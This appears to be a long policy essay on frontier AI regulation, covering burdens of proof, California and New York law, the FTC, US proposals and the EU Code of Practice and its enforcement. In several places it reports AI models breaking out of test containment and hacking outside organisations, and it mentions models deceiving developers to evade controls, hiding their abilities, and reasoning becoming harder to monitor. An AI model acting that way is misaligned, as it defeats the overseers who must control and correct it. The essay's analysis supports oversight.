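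Some dangers also leave little evidence until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. A regulator who waited for evidence of harm before acting would have had none until the explosion.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a company may do with its AI systems, from process rules, which govern how it does its work. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence.

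They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports, and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI safety institute.

They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to be wary of such calls, but similar wording doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong or insincere. The argument for process rules is just as strong without the comparison.

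A developer might object that 15 new duties are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading labs have already promised to do the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This answer is good for those labs but weaker for smaller companies. Another objection is that information gathered under process rules could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

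One of the main targets of Casper and colleagues is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers. It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". It also set milestones, such as listing the ways AI could cause harm and studying the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues call the milestones too vague and point out that researchers had already published such lists. They add that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, such as Meta and Databricks, and that the article did not disclose these ties. That was a serious omission, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

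The two sides agree on more than this suggests. The 2024 article applied its high standard only to highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues also accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they mainly fear that politicians will use the slogan to block lighter rules too.

In the same month as his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Medical policy often relies on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of AI evaluation too immature for such a strict requirement. They would also accept simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, so that a government could act before anyone was hurt.

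Their motto is "trust but verify", and they recommend published safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harmful incidents. These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 measures, so by June 2025 several people who had asked for a high standard of evidence were endorsing rules that would produce evidence. Neither they nor their critics had yet said how much evidence would justify keeping a model off the market.

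### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

In 2023 the scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress to create an FDA-like system for widely deployed AI products. Carpenter, whose reputation theory of the FDA was described earlier, and Ezell examined whether such a system would work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing with a government veto based on the results. Such regulation relies on several conditions that drugs mostly meet but frontier AI mostly does not.

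When regulators approve a drug, they approve a particular molecule, and the thousands of patients who take it all provide evidence about the same thing. After an AI model is approved, developers and users can retrain it or connect it to new tools, which may give it abilities the regulators never saw. A law that required approval would have to specify how much a model can change before it must be approved again.

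The danger also has to come mainly from the product's sale or use. A drug that fails its trials can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and a model can do damage during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety tests, so a veto over their release would not have prevented the break-in. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, such as before a large training run.

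Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and can estimate how often it occurs and what it leads to. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and a test of an AI model can miss a danger in the same way.

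Someone also has to check that companies run the tests and abide by the results. Drug trials take place in hospitals, where doctors and funding agencies can observe them, while a lab can test a model in private. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but AI developers faced no comparable oversight. Companies might also move their work abroad, or release models that anyone can download and alter. But training a leading model takes so much computing power that data centre operators would probably notice, and the number of companies that can afford it may stay small.

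These are good reasons not to copy the FDA, but most of them don't support requiring the government to prove that a model is dangerous. If nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the government will struggle to prove danger just as much as a lab will struggle to prove safety. Whichever side has the burden of proof will lose, so legislators still have to choose whether they would rather risk blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one.

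Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI models. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let the government act only against drugs already on the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. European regulators were once more lenient but moved towards the American system. AI regulators might likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell see a problem with this gradual approach because a society may not be able to recover from the worst AI disasters and learn from them.

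### What California and New York require

American states have chosen process rules. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as similar in most respects.

| Duty | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 |
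|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Must cover risk assessment, work with outside parties, and security, among other topics | The same, in more detail |
| Follow the framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Report on new models | Publish a report when releasing a frontier model | Much the same |
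| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |

Californian developers must report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. They don't have to report deception in a test designed to provoke it. This exemption is sensible, because labs would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests.

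Large developers in California must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This partly deals with the danger of unreleased models, which a rule about sales would miss. The law also protects employees who work on risk and report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. These employees may know about evidence the company has chosen not to publish, so protecting them could matter more than some of the reports.

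Neither state requires a lab to prove that its model is safe. If California takes a lab to court over its framework, the state has to prove that the lab did not do what it said it would do, but not that the model is dangerous.

In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards for models with high cybersecurity ability, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own wording, and OpenAI could have avoided it by promising less.

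A broken promise to stop training at a definite test score is much easier to detect than a broken promise to take "appropriate" measures against "significant" risks. The law therefore puts the more careful lab, which made the precise promise, at greater legal risk. This leaves it worse off unless customers or investors reward its precision.

Labs can also rewrite their frameworks. California requires a large developer that makes an important change to publish the new version within 30 days and justify it, but the state does not have to agree. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, so a court can now enforce only the newer, weaker text. Anthropic gave reasons other than the law for the change, and there is no sign that the law caused it.

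The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's own framework allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Labs therefore still decide how much risk is unreasonable, which a court might have had to decide under the ban.

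SB 53 improves on voluntary promises because a lab must publish its framework and follow it. Its basic design resembles that of REACH, since companies must supply information but don't need approval. But REACH specifies which tests companies must run, while SB 53 lets each lab choose its own.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

Labs also talk about safety in advertisements, interviews and policy documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies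 had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's decision. The agency does not have to show that anyone was hurt. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A lab that tells customers its safeguards stop nearly all attacks should already have tests that support this. If it says independent experts confirmed the result, it should have their findings too.

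This gives labs a modest burden of proof, but they can reduce it by claiming less. It will be hard to prove that a lab deceived anyone if it called a risk "low" and admitted uncertainty. The FTC can also act against unfair practices regardless of what a company has said, but it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that customers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, this would be about as hard as proving unreasonable risk under the old chemicals law.

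The state laws and the deception standard work better together because California and New York require labs to publish safety claims, and the FTC can act if those claims mislead customers. But none of these rules stops a lab from releasing a model it honestly describes as dangerous, if the lab's framework permits the release.

### Who would have the last word?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two proposals and finds that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a model's release. Anthropic's proposal was closer to the system for approving aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity,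 biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research.

Members of Congress were also working on bills, including a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July two of the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, joined other members in proposing the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national rules on transparency, incident reports and risk assessment, and add independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September the labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills.

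Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list the other main elements:

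- Independent auditors would check the companies, and some evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.
- The government could block training as well as releases.

The waiting period is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has voluntarily adopted as an experiment. Amodei argues for legislation because a voluntary delay does not bind competitors. The government's speed also matters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that in four years models went from barely managing one line of sensible code to doing most of the programming at major AI companies. The EPA took more than twice that long to prepare its asbestos ban.

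The proposal would give the government much better evidence, but the burden of proof would depend on how Congress worded the veto. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under that wording, officials might have to show the risk before they could act, as the EPA must for a chemical already on sale. If a lab instead had to pass a test before release, an unclear result would count against the lab. Unclear results would be common, since Anthropic already finds it hard to tell whether its models have crossed its own biology thresholds.

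Leaders of other labs also called for limits that day but did not simply endorse Amodei's plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed a global pact to keep humans in control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

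David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Sacks is describing an older suspicion, that established companies support regulation because it keeps out competitors. This differs from capture in the sociologists' sense, because the United States has no frontier AI regulator to capture yet. The suspicion is worth taking seriously, since a company that helps write the first rules can shape them around what it already does, and Anthropic has already adopted versions of some of the measures. But a veto over training and a wait of two or three months would also cost Anthropic money, because its business depends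 on keeping its models among the most advanced.

The complaint about costs depends on whom the law would cover. California exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, and the FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements by size. A federal law could do the same, although AI safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. Custom models are a harder problem because many are altered versions of larger ones. Congress would have to decide when a business that modifies a powerful model has made a new one, and whether the business or the original lab must produce the evidence.

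## How was the European standard negotiated, and has it held?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that such models make possible. The Act doesn't specify what evidence would show that a company has done this. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is meant to specify it. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

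The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### Who wrote the Code?

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts wrote three drafts before the final version and invited written comments on each.

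In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs describe a collaborative effort by hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society. The AI Office had selected the chairs partly for their lack of financial interests. They received 427 submissions before they began drafting, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, and wrote that this feedback had led to substantial changes. They also held workshops for model providers, the companies whose models the Code would cover.

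Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, investigated the drafting through interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that workshops for providers gave them direct access to the chairs that nobody else had. About 350 other organisations were limited to working groups and crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones the chairs should answer, and could respond during the meetings only with emojis. Several sources said the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

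Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be true, because the developers were a small minority of participants but had better access to the people writing the text. It made sense to consult developers separately, since they knew most about how labs test models. Hauray found that medicines regulators met companies privately for the same reason. The lack of minutes is harder to defend, because other participants could read each new draft but couldn't see which arguments had changed it.

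The short deadlines also favoured large companies. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024, with comments due by 15 January. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reports that many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process and summarised some of the comments had commercial ties to Microsoft, Google and other providers. A professor of public management told the Observatory that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

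### What changed between the drafts

The clearest sign of industry influence is the treatment of discrimination. The second draft had one list of systemic risks that every provider had to assess and another of risks that providers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the first list to the second, and the third draft made that change.

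The timing and the shared wording suggest that lobbying mattered, but there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Without the minutes, outsiders can't tell which reason persuaded the chairs.

The campaigners published their findings before the final version came out. That version names four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, including those to non-discrimination and privacy, but they decide whether any of these are systemic.

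In the third draft, the chairs also dropped the performance indicators and said they had sharpened the reporting requirements instead. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had included preliminary indicators, some of them numerical, to track whether a company was keeping its commitments. Good indicators would have given the AI Office a fixed test of compliance, although companies might have learned to meet them without reducing the risk. The Office now has to judge each company's report individually, which takes more expertise.

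The second and third drafts each had a separate commitment on external evaluation. The second draft's was called "External risk assessment". The third draft's covered assessment both before and after release but exempted models considered safe enough. The final chapter has no separate commitment, and its main rule on external evaluation is in an appendix on model evaluations. Signatories have to follow the appendix as much as the main text, so the move did not itself weaken the rule. The final version still exempts some models, which matters more than the move.

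External evaluation therefore survived the negotiations despite industry opposition. One participant told the campaigners that companies had fought much harder over copyright, where several requirements became obligations to make "reasonable efforts". The outcome partly fits Abraham's theory of corporate bias, since the providers had better access than anyone else. But companies did not get everything they wanted, and independent experts wrote the text.

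The companies could also refuse to sign the Code. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," one civil society representative said. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened not to sign without significant changes. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta stayed out, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Hauray described drug companies using similar leverage by threatening to withdraw an application. But a drug company that withdraws can't sell the drug, whereas Meta can still sell its models as long as it complies with the Act in some other way.

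### What evidence the Code requires

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It has to give the AI Office a detailed justification, so it must produce the evidence. But the company itself decides whether to go ahead, and it doesn't need the Office's approval before release.

Tests must be at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice, meaning the methods that providers themselves accept as best. A lab therefore can't defend a weak test by saying its competitors use it too, and the standard should rise as testing improves. But nobody can look up what the standard requires on a given day, so the lab and the AI Office may disagree about whether a new method is already the state of the art or still an experiment.

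The chapter also sets three conditions for a rigorous test:

- Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the setting in which the testers worked. A lab can show this with a large enough sample, for example, or by repeating the test under different conditions.
- External validity means that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. A lab might describe how the test differs from real use.
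- Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same materials and methods. A lab can give those materials to the AI Office in confidence instead of publishing them.

These conditions go further than Good Laboratory Practice, under which a laboratory could keep perfect records of a test too insensitive to find the harm. The Code also requires testers to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities. But it sets no minimum number of trials, so a lab could argue that either 520 or 30,000 clean trials were enough, even though Kaur's calculations showed that the two support very different claims.

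A lab must define risk tiers, or levels of danger, for each of the four main risks. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The lab then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Its estimate of the risk can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

The lab must also leave a safety margin for weak elicitation, for improvements after the tests, and for safeguards that attackers might defeat. Suppose a tier begins at 80% on a virology test, and a model scores 70%. If better elicitation has added up to 15 points in the past, the model might be able to score 85%. With a 15-point margin, the lab would treat any model that scored 65% or more as having reached the tier.

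The safety margin could matter in doubtful cases, because it should make doubt count against the lab. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its CB-2 threshold, although it called the judgement much less clear than before. But the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a lab can comply with a small margin if it can justify it.

The lab sets out its evidence in a Model Report, which it must normally give to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the lab is acting in good faith and supplies the main justification immediately. The report must cover every relevant test result and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents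 a lab from showing only its most flattering samples, although five would rarely reveal an uncommon failure.

The lab must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update the report when one of them occurs. If a lab states beforehand that, for example, a successful attack on its filters would undermine its case, it will find such an attack harder to explain away. Reed and colleagues had looked for something similar in the system cards for three leading models and not found it. The lab must normally also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

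The AI Office sees much better evidence than the public does. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

### When outsiders must test a model

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the lab for money or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable time for most evaluations. After release, the lab must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find.

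There are two exceptions to testing before release. One is for a lab that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a lab has less reason to help the field grow if it can go ahead without them. The exception also leaves room for disputes about who is qualified.

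To help settle these disputes, the AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026. Their response was mostly positive, but they asked for clearer criteria, including on financial independence.

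The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

### Safe because it resembles an older model

To use this exception, a lab first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment and whose Model Report has reached the AI Office, or any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In either case, the lab must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

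The lab then compares the new model with the reference model for each systemic risk. The new model qualifies if it meets all three conditions:

1. The lab foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The lab may disregard small increases that don't materially increase the risk.
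3. The lab knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no external evaluation for that risk, and the lab doesn't have to give outsiders free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the lab can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. The rule saves work on cheaper versions of existing models, which might otherwise take evaluators' time away from the most capable ones. A lab couldn't honestly use the rule for a much more powerful model, because its scores would be too high.

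However, quick tests may fail to show that a new model is more powerful. Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, and if an old and a new model both score near 100%, it is hard to tell from the scores which is more dangerous. The rule partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art tests and a margin for measurement error.

The exemption for older models is also generous. A model already on the European market when the Code appeared could serve as a safe reference model without having been through the Code's assessment, if its developer had no reason to think it unsafe. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. These are the three models whose system cards Reed and colleagues found incomplete.

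More importantly, the chapter doesn't clearly prohibit labs from using a model that qualified through similarity as the reference for another. Whether such a model has completed the full assessment is debatable, because it skipped external evaluation but the assessment itself allows for that exception. If labs can chain models this way, and each new model scores 2% higher than the last, the eleventh will score about 22% higher than the first, though no single increase would look important. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring labs to compare every new model with one that outsiders had tested.

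### What happened with food and hip implants

Regulators have used similar shortcuts before. In 1993 the OECD proposed that if a genetically modified food was "substantially equivalent" to a conventional one, regulators could treat the two alike. Companies typically compared the nutrients and known toxins in both. This was practical because researchers can't feed animals huge doses of a whole food as they can of a single chemical. But Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer objected in *Nature* in 1999 that nobody had defined how different a food could be before it stopped being equivalent. They wanted biological and toxicological tests instead.

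Until 2003, the European Union let companies sell some genetically modified foods after notifying the authorities that the foods were equivalent to conventional ones. It then ended this shortcut and required a full safety assessment. The new law kept the comparison with conventional foods as a useful step but stated that it was not itself a safety assessment. Large scientific reviews have not found the approved foods more dangerous than conventional ones, so the case against the shortcut rested on its limited evidence of safety rather than on any disaster.

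American rules for medical devices show more clearly how small steps can add up. Since 1976, companies have been able to sell many kinds of device, usually without a clinical trial, by showing the FDA that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can go back to devices sold before 1976, which the FDA had never reviewed.

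The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, in this way. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced the chain of comparisons behind it through 95 devices over more than five decades. Each comparison may have looked reasonable, but the implant reached patients without anyone having properly tested it in people. The company recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

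Like devices from before 1976, models that were on sale before July 2025 can support later products without having met the new standard themselves. The European rule is stricter when a reference model loses its status, because the lab then has six months to find another or put the newer model through everything it had skipped. In the United States, a device can stay on the market after its predicate is recalled.

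AI models could also drift faster than hip implants, because labs release new versions every few months. But the original comparison would be easier to keep for AI than it was for implants, because a lab can rerun a quick, inexpensive test on the original reference model, whereas a company could hardly repeat a clinical study of a device from the 1960s.

### The choices the Code leaves to labs

The chapter is much more specific about the information a lab must provide than about how good the results must be.

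| Subject | What the Code requires | What the lab decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | State-of-the-art, valid and reproducible methods | Which tests to run and how many trials |
| Risk tiers | Measurable levels, including one the model has not reached | Where each level begins |
| Safety margin | An allowance for weak elicitation, later improvements and failed safeguards | How large it is |
| Acceptable risk | A written justification and the conditions that would undermine it | Whether the risk is acceptable |
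| External evaluation | Qualified, independent evaluators with enough time and access | Whom to appoint |

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, safety claims, argues that this hides an important kind of evidence. Labs have to justify some of their criteria, but they make many other judgements that readers can easily mistake for technical details. Martino Lena gives three examples:

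- OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra. This reflects a view about whether it is worse to overestimate an ability or to miss it.
- OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better science can describe that risk but can't by itself determine whether the risk is acceptable.
- Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then promised a few days later to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each decision was at the company's discretion.

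Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle at which a lab has to make such judgements. For each point, the lab would report what it decided and on what principle. The Office could compare labs' answers and question a lab whose answers differed from the rest, but it wouldn't tell labs what to decide.

The way a lab counts refusals can change a model's score a great deal. If every lab had to state its method in the same place, the Office could see at once whether two scores were comparable. Today it may have to search a long report for the method, and the lab may not have explained why it chose it.

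Under the proposal, labs could still give the same vague reason for every choice, and the Office would need people who could recognise evasive answers. A longer list could also give opponents more to dispute, as with the EPA's cancer principles. Deciding which choices belong on the list would itself be boundary work, because calling a choice a value judgement gives people other than engineers a say in it. Even so, the list would make it harder for labs to choose which judgements outsiders see, and it would add little work for a lab that can already explain its decisions.

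The list would not settle how much risk is too much. If all the labs used small safety margins, the Office would see that they agreed but would still need a reason to say the margins were too small.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order companies to reduce a risk, and fine them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports.

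The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) makes the Commission less dependent on the evidence that labs choose to supply. It lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how the model works), and the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the lab's own employees have, or more. It can also make the lab turn off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers are doing, so that the lab can't learn in advance which tests matter.

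The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the lab or any other provider in at least the previous twelve months. This could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because many of them work with labs.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, if there is a risk of serious harm and it has preliminarily found that the company broke the law. This power comes close to the veto that American legislators have debated, but the Commission has to justify using it. Before fining a company, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

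The Commission needs enough skilled people to use these powers. In July 2025 the Code's chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Soares reports that a year later the unit had 38, out of 145 staff across the whole Office. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget.

The Office can get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An employee who knows about an unreported test failure could save the Office months of work.

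Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". The American government was criticising European digital rules at the time. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. A Commission official, by contrast, spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with companies.

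### The first requests

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face weeks before the powers took effect. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. On 1 August, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to be prepared. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers, so this account reflects their side.

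OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents about the incidents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape.

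This was an early sign that a lab's own account of an incident would not be enough. But neither the Commission nor the companies have published the documents, so other labs can't learn what was missing. Nobody outside the Commission can yet check its reasoning the way Mulinari and Davis checked the FDA's reasoning on Relenza.

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to answer three:

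- In which cases did their models breach containment?
- Did any of these cases affect the European Union?
- What have they changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices?

Asking about every case was sensible because Anthropic's first search of its own records had missed one of the break-ins. The third question matters because a company can report an incident fully without changing its risk assessment.

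### Does the law cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the dispute in October.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service, and said the legislators had never imagined such a case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports an unnamed official's statement that the Commission would not enforce the rules in the testing phase, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the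 European market. The official gave the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which also affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants the power, but not whether the Act grants it. The Commission's better argument is that the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if it covered nothing before release. Scannell's reading also has a practical advantage, because labs need to know which rules apply while they run dangerous tests, and they might test less if every failed experiment could lead to a fine. But this concern is weaker when the experiment harms someone outside the lab.

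The Code itself covers development. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, keep models in secure environments, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so breaking one of these promises doesn't by itself prove that a company broke the law. But having signed the Code makes it harder for either company to argue that nobody expected it to guard against an escape.

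The Commission may also avoid the dispute by looking at models the companies later released. A signatory must update its Model Report if a serious incident involving the model or a similar model undermines the justification for releasing the model. The Office could therefore ask whether a company's reports took account of the escapes, without regulating the tests. This would improve the evidence about models on sale but would not help with a dangerous model that a company never sells.

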